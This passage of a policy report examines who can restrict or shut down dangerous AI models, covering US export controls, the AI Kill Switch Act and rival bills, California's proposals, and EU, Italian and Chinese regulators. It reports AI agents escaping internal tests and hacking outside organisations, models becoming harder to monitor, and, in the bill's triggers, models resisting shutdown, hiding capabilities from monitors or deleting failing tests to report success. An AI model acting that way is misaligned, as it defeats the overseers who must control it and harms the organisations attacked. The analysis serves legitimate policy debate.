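BIS has not explained why the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, links the episode to a continuing dispute between Lutnick and Bessent. Bessent said several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on the Entity List because they suspected it of diverting chips to China. President Trump said Lutnick may have delayed the decision to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule.

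Commerce is still the issuing authority, and the rule came out in Kessler's name, but other departments affect what it covers. The State Department identifies the countries under an arms embargo, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains, so the department indirectly decides whose companies the rule restricts. The Commerce Secretary can add to the five countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS processes the licence applications, and a committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce, votes on additions to the Entity List.

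BIS also investigates violations and imposes fines, while the Justice Department prosecutes deliberate violations. BIS's harshest penalty for a named company is a *denial order*, which bars the company from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR and forbids everyone else to supply it with those items.

The best-known example is ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had admitted making illegal shipments to Iran. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and it activated a seven-year denial order it had previously suspended. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations, although no American official had entered its factories. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to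 replace its board.

A denial order could do similar damage to an AI developer's supply of chips, but BIS cannot issue one merely because a model is dangerous. BIS uses denial orders to punish breaches of export law. It can also issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing the company, but only to prevent an imminent breach. A developer that bought its chips lawfully and trained a dangerous model on them has not breached export law.

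### Allied suppliers

The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan each license exports under their own law. In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for some of ASML's advanced machines, using a provision of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets member states control additional goods on public security grounds. In the same year Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In June 2025 Taiwan's economy ministry added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own list of restricted foreign companies.

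None of these ministries takes instructions from BIS. If the four governments wanted to stop a developer from getting chips by any route, the United States would have to restrict the designers and Taiwan the factories. The Netherlands and Japan would have to restrict the equipment makers, so that nobody could build a replacement factory. Each would need grounds in its own statutes and might have to defend its decision in its own courts. This is slow, but it means four governments look at the evidence instead of one.

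Washington can shorten the process by using the foreign direct product rule, and that option affects its negotiations with allies. In December 2024 it exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new rule on chipmaking equipment because both had their own controls. Three months earlier, the Dutch government had taken over the export licensing of two older ASML machines from the United States. Allies can also influence American controls. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* interprets some American equipment controls of October 2023 as an attempt to match recent Dutch and Japanese ones.

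Under the November 2026 rule, a chip designer headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorised", according to Holland & Knight. Unless BIS has already approved that designer, a Taiwanese factory that makes certain advanced chips for it needs an American licence to deliver them, even if neither Israel nor Taiwan objects.

### Smuggling, stockpiles and Chinese chips

Chinese developers have kept producing strong models through four years of American chip controls, so either chips are getting past the controls or the controls matter less than their supporters hoped. Smuggling is part of the explanation, though its scale is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale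 of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says some of the chips may have gone to China, though this is still only a suspicion.

Supporters reply that imperfect controls can still be useful. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, and it is hard to hide the tens of thousands needed for the largest training runs. The new rule's presumption of knowledge also makes it riskier for sellers not to ask who a data centre's customers are, although a smuggler who forges shipping documents can also forge a customer list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and that Malaysia will make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

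Renting in small amounts may be an easier way round the rule. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres without any of them reaching the threshold, provided the data centres had no other restricted customers. Because the rule counts linked data centres together, the company could not lawfully join the ten sites for one large training run, but it could still use them to run trained models for a great many people.

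Stockpiles are a bigger problem in an emergency. In June 2026 BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed a licence for advanced chips, but it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* adds that nobody knew how many chips had gone out during the year Commerce left this route open. Installed chips fall behind newer ones, but that takes years, which is too slow to help when a model is already doing harm.

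The United States is also adding to China's stock of chips. In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of some powerful chips to China case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, and Chinese buyers must screen their remote users. One argument for such sales is that Chinese developers who rely on American chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's, so Washington would still have something to withhold later. But larger sales now could also help those developers manage for longer without new chips.

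China's own chips are the most lasting limit on this power. BIS claims some authority over them. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American rules. The reason is presumably that Huawei may have needed American technology to make them. The warning could deter the operator of a Malaysian data centre who also buys from Nvidia. It threatens a Chinese developer using Chinese chips in China much less. For now, supply limits the use of Chinese chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though that estimate is now well out of date. Each new American restriction also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

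## A domestic emergency agency with power to shut models down

Export law applies to a dangerous model only if someone exports something, and a ban on new chips is too slow to stop a model already running. Some American legislators want a statute that would name an official who can order a developer to shut a model down, define the emergencies that justify the order, and let the developer appeal.

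In late November 2026, a domestic emergency agency with power to shut models down was still a proposal. Neither Congress nor California, home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies by its governor's count, had enacted such a power. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September, promising internal controls and outside audits, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* stresses that it is voluntary and puts no federal agency in charge.

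### The case against improvising

Most supporters of a statute accept that the government had a real concern in June, when it used export law to cut off Anthropic's models, but they object to how it decided. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts a governance process, which has published thresholds and deadlines, with discretion that depends on relationships and often on politics. She rejects the claim that national security requires keeping the thresholds secret. Export rules have long stated publicly how strong encryption must be before it needs a licence, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified.

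Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a release approved. He expected officials to keep refusing until they had a standard to apply.

Anthropic's Amodei would give the blocking power he called for in June to a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. OpenAI, by contrast, proposed in June that government evaluators test models and recommend fixes but have no power to block a release, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

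### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue orders under the act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and critical services from attack. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

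The bill covers an AI system that meets three tests. The computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company operates the system and offers it to others online. The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Taken literally, the last test excludes every new model, because a model released in June earned nothing the year before. Fable could not have qualified until 2027. CISA could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it must do every year. The tests also exclude a developer that publishes its weights and runs no service of its own, though they could cover a cloud company that earns enough from hosting those weights.

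The Secretary could issue an order after finding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
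- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its weights.

Only the second kind of incident requires a minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that it can report success is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and the Secretary could call that an incident. But the order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown in that case.

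In another respect the power is surprisingly narrow, because the Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, not in response to even an imminent threat. Anadolu Agency reports that Lieu cited Fable and Mythos as evidence that the law had fallen behind. Yet the Act would probably not have authorised the June shutdown, since nobody had reported that either model had caused deaths or escaped control.

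It is also doubtful whether the Act would have covered the incident that prompted it. Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to the Act's exclusion for structured testing and adds that OpenAI had not released one of the models. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, the adversarial testing it excludes, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment.

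Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto it. The order could be narrower than a full shutdown. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider a graduated scheme in which a company might slow the model down, disable one capability, suspend the model, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent cases, for example, could be far better off with an earlier version than with no model at all.

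The company would carry out the order itself, because Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check its compliance. The company could use the preserved weights to restore a model after a mistaken shutdown, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

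The Secretary could impose fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. Alternatively, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue. A company that only just met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day from its model, so a fine of $20 million a day would seriously threaten it.

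A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request would not delay the order, and it would count as denied if the Secretary did not decide within five days. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't specify whether that court may suspend the order in the meantime, but federal appeals courts ordinarily have this power and nothing in the text removes it.

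### The competing federal plans

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the same month. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could stop a training run before anyone was hurt, which the Kill Switch Act would not allow. But this would give the power to the Commerce Department, which wrote the June letter to Anthropic.

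Anthropic has drafted a bill with stricter limits. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be stopped, and a federal judge in Washington would decide. Stopping a model would require an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

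Trahan published an outline of a further bill, apparently the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text has followed, so it is not yet possible to compare the bill's definition of an emergency with "imminent catastrophic risk" or with the four incidents in Lieu's bill.

### California's recommendations

In 2024 California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers, before training a model, to have the ability to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. A California State Assembly committee analysing an earlier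 version of SB 53 noted that the bill did not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down.

Newsom changed course after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked the state's Government Operations Agency for recommendations, including on a kill switch that independent organisations would keep testing. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

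The report recommends that state officials be able to stop a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says a shutdown order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer won a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. According to CalMatters, the power would apply when a company refused to contain the system itself.

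California's version therefore has two safeguards that Lieu's bill lacks, a standard of evidence and a duty to lift the order. It would also let officials act before the harm occurs. They would probably learn of critical incidents sooner, because the report would cut the deadline for reporting them from 15 days to 48 hours. Lieu's bill allows 15 days, and many emergencies would be over by then. California would also make licensed auditors give the state their unredacted findings, so officials would not have to rely only on the developer's account.

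It is less clear who would give the order. UA.News and CalMatters refer only to state officials, so the legislature may have to choose. The choice matters because the head of the Office of Emergency Services answers to the governor, while voters elect the attorney general separately.

The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

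### Why a domestic shutdown works abroad

The measures in Lieu's bill have no territorial limit. To "stop inference" means to stop the model from producing answers, wherever the user is. When a developer shuts down a model on the servers it controls, a bank in Frankfurt loses access at the same moment as a bank in Fresno.

Foreign users would have one protection they lacked in June, when the order was formally aimed only at them. A full emergency shutdown would apply to Americans from the start, so the official who ordered it would face anger from companies and voters at home. But the bill doesn't prevent an order that cuts off only foreign accounts, provided it is proportionate to the incident.

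Lieu's bill gives foreign authorities no role. The Secretary would consult two American officials and report to Congress. Germany's government would receive a notice only if it used or operated the model and notifying it was practicable. The bill's only provision about other countries lets CISA investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law". Published accounts of California's report and the FRONTIER Act mention no foreign role either, although CalMatters reports that California's safety standards would refer to international ones. A foreign government could request a shutdown but not order one, and it could use diplomatic channels to protest one it considered mistaken.

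### Dividing the power between Washington and the states

A foreign government's protest against a Californian order would be awkward, because Washington conducts diplomacy for the states. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because it interfered with the President's diplomacy. A developer might use that decision to challenge a state shutdown that cut off an allied government. But in 2023 the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers affected were outside the state.

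Congress could settle the matter by displacing state law, but its members disagree about how much to displace. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to stop a model but be unable to require new audits and reports that would show when to use it. Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lieu's bill has no clause displacing state shutdown powers, and he has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones.

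If both the federal government and California had the power to shut models down, a company could usually obey both orders by keeping the model off, so the stricter order would prevail in practice. Suppose CISA accepted a developer's return to an earlier version, but California wanted that version off too. Users in the other 49 states and abroad would also lose it, and Lieu's bill has no procedure for resolving the disagreement.

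A mistaken shutdown is also more likely if two authorities can order one. The argument for accepting that risk is that the federal authority may refuse to act. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, and a Secretary of Homeland Security whom he can fire might not shut down a model even after a serious incident. Newsom gave federal inaction as the reason for his executive order.

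### Vague triggers and political misuse

Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar complaint about the November proposals and warns that the shutdown procedure may go untested until an emergency.

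Lieu can answer much of this from his bill, which says who issues orders, lists the incidents and requires companies to maintain the means to shut their models down. The bill's weak point is its definition of loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would work out which incidents count, but the bill's instruction to update definitions applies only to the definitions of companies and systems. Anthropic's numerical thresholds look more precise, but a judge would have to predict whether a model was about to kill 50 people, which no test can reliably measure.

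Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were very unlikely to be able to use the power immediately against a cyberattack, and "far more likely" to use it wrongly. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. He has a good point about speed, especially given the 15-day reporting period. But the duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism would be useful even if Homeland Security never issued an order, because the company could use it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models.

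Political misuse is harder to rule out. A Secretary could call a minor fault a loss of control and use it to punish a company that had displeased the President. The bill would make this more difficult than it was in June, because the order would have to be proportionate, Congress would get a report and a court could review the finding. But the bill sets no deadline for the report, and a company could lose many customers before the court ruled.

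The bill also leaves export law as it is, so even if it passes, Commerce will keep whatever power it had over Anthropic in June. An administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could send another is-informed letter, unless Congress also forbade using export controls for this purpose. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November.

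## The regulator of the market where the model is offered

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to tell the developer of a general-purpose AI model to withdraw it from sale in all 27 member states. The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude can. It applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

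The argument for giving the power to the market's regulator is that every country already decides what companies may sell to its people. A Japanese carmaker that wants to sell in France has to meet European brake standards, and this is not generally regarded as interference with Japan. A developer that dislikes the rules can stay out of the market. If it sells there, the regulator can act on its own territory, where international law leaves it the most freedom. The regulator is also responsible for the people the model may harm, whereas Commerce did not have to consider European hospitals when it cut off Fable.

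A market regulator can also act against developers that the US government cannot command. If Moonshot AI offers Kimi K2.7 in Europe and breaks the EU AI Act, the European Commission can tell it to stop.

### The EU procedure

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and directs it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

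An investigation can begin with a request for information. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer has to provide and by when, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate a danger to the Union as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

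*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission may require the developer to give testers access to the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and anything else the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the testers did. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object in writing to an expert it considers unqualified or biased.

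American export law could hinder these tests. If Commerce's June restrictions had still been in force in August, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let the AI Office's European staff use Fable.

*Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the basic duties of every general-purpose developer, such as documentation and a copyright policy;
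- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Only the second kind expressly depends on an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request a withdrawal without testing the model first. A developer would argue that a withdrawal can hardly be "necessary" before anyone has established what is wrong, and I think a court would have some sympathy with that argument unless the case was urgent.

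The AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and declare the matter closed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case without admitting wrongdoing. The Implementing Regulation lists grounds on which the Commission can reopen a closed case, including broken commitments, misleading information and a significant change in the risk. Anthropic got Fable back by making similar promises, but Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing his controls.

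### Why Article 93 says "request"

The Act does not explain why Article 93 uses the word "request" for what is supposed to be its strongest measure. The most likely reason is that the drafters wanted developers to cooperate and used the same verb for every step from asking for documents to recalling a model. The European Commission's enforcement FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes informal compliance talks as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

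*Article 101* makes the request compulsory by letting the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing is itself a ground for a fine, separate from the fault that led to the request. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request for information or denies testers access, although Christoph gives a figure of 1% for those offences.

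Christoph calculates that a 3% fine would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. But the fine would come only after the violation. Article 93 does not let the Commission switch a model off or have somebody else do it, and Article 101 sets no daily penalty for continued refusal, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act does. A determined developer could keep selling the model while the Commission prepared its case.

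Enforcement would take time. Article 94 of the Act borrows a rule from EU product-safety law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure against it. If the developer then refuses to withdraw the model, the Commission must send it preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The developer has at least 21 days to submit a written reply of up to 50 pages. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows that the March draft allowed only 14 days. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, while its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the evidence unredacted. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, excluding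 time spent in court.

The Implementing Regulation has a much faster procedure for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures by formal decision, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

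Interim measures are the closest the EU comes to an emergency shutdown order, but their legal basis looks weak. The Commission added them by regulation after Parliament and the member states had left them out of Article 93. That regulation is based on two provisions of the Act, which authorise the Commission to set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings leading to fines. A developer could argue that a power to keep a product off the market goes beyond such arrangements. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as an offence, so the Commission would probably have to fine the developer for the underlying breach.

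### The AI Office and national authorities

The law also distinguishes a model from an *AI system*, the product people use. GPT-6 Astra is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on it. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office more control over systems. Article 75 now divides the work as follows.

| What needs supervision | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
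| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system whose developer, or its corporate group, also made the model | AI Office, with the exceptions below |
| A system that is or forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system that one company builds on another company's model | National authority |
| Exceptions: certain regulated products such as medical devices; critical infrastructure; the courts; certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions | National authority |

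If a Spanish company sells a recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model, a Spanish authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The Spanish authority could order the company to withdraw the tool in Spain, but it could not use the AI Act to make OpenAI withdraw the model. It could ask the Commission to act.

The AI Office has stronger powers over a system such as ChatGPT than over the model behind it. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority, the type of body that removes unsafe products from shops. Under the EU's general product rules, such an authority can itself order a product withdrawn if the company fails to fix the problem. As a last resort against a serious risk, it can have internet companies block access to a website. Before restricting a system in a member state, the AI Office must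 notify that country's authority, which cannot veto the restriction.

The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises, but only inside the Union. It could enter an OpenAI office in Dublin but not one in San Francisco. If a company obstructs an inspection, national police can help the Office carry it out.

But for now, the AI Office has few grounds to use these powers against an ordinary chatbot. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those in regulated products. Until then, the main rules for AI systems are bans on certain practices and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

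### The first use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining the power, but accounts differ on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August 2026, which was a Saturday. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives Monday 24 August. His date is more likely right, because his firm represents model developers in the EU and deals with the AI Office for them. The later date probably comes from the announcement, since Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies.

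Some of the requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Virkkunen later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Mätzler reports that the AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". The heading is confusing because Article 75a lets a company ignore a "simple request" about an AI system, though any answer it gives must be truthful. Article 91, which covers models, has no voluntary requests. A developer "shall supply" the information, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

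Over the summer, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had broken into three outside organisations during tests. On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about these incidents, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though developers have to report them. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

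KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026) says the Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. No restriction, withdrawal or fine had followed by then.

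Three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have urged European leaders to let the Commission go as far as removing models from the market. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to check developers' claims independently, because the strictest duties depend on those claims. The AI Office may not have enough staff to do this. Before the enforcement powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

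### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European regulators had already cut off AI services under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets a national data-protection authority stop a company from processing personal data, and a chatbot cannot serve people without processing what they type.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no evident legal basis for training on personal data, gave people too little information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and on 28 April OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December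 2024. OpenAI challenged the fine, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled it in March 2026.

The order worked much like Lutnick's letter, in that neither expressly told the developer to shut down a chatbot. But users outside Italy kept access to ChatGPT, because OpenAI could roughly identify users in Italy from their internet connections, whereas Anthropic could not check citizenship. Orders based on users' location therefore tend to cause less disruption abroad than orders based on their citizenship.

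The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The regulator asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly still use it. DeepSeek's model weights also remained free to download.

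The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so DeepSeek's legal argument was weak. But the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had less leverage over DeepSeek than over OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to do business in Italy and had reason to negotiate. DeepSeek had no office there that the Garante could search and little evident need for Italian revenue.

The Garante could also act more freely in both cases because neither developer had a main office in the EU at the time. In February 2024 OpenAI made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users' data. Ireland's authority now leads the supervision of OpenAI, and Italy can normally act alone only in urgent cases and for up to three months.

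### China's approval before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice this covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system through its provincial offices and publishes lists of registered services. It had registered 302 by the end of 2024.

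Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, a developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to copyright infringement. Testers would put a sample of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. Much of this testing enforces political censorship, so Chinese approval is poor evidence that a model could not, for example, help a hacker.

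China's procedure still has an advantage for a regulator worried about dangerous models. A chatbot stays off the Chinese market until officials have processed its application, while in the EU a developer can start selling and the AI Office needs a reason to intervene. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission but does not need its permission. However, Chinese officials can also delay a harmless product by doing nothing.

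The CAC can ask other Chinese bodies to block a foreign service that breaks the rules, so it can close the Chinese market to it without the developer's cooperation. The Commission can block a website only in narrow circumstances.

### What a market regulator cannot reach

The Chinese rules do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests.

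Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the break-outs. The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the break-outs as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is fairly strong for a model the company was already selling when the incident happened, but much weaker for one it never intended to sell, because Article 55 applies only to models that meet the definition.

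Even if the Commission won that argument, withdrawing the model from the European market would be the wrong remedy, because the developer could still run it in California for its own researchers. The Commission would have to request safety measures instead, such as better isolation of the test environment, and would have trouble checking them from Brussels.

The Commission could tell the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing the weights in Europe, but existing copies would stay in circulation. Article 93 covers only *providers*, broadly the companies that develop models or market them as their own, so the Commission could not use it against a website that merely hosts the files or a company that runs a copy on its own servers. National authorities could act against some products built on the model, one at a time.

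A market order also leaves the model available everywhere else, and a developer can leave the market instead of complying. Developers lose more by leaving a larger market, so this power gives the EU far more leverage than it gives Uruguay. Such an order also gives the developer's home government a reason to interfere. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

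## Mutual recognition: orders issued in one state and carried out in another

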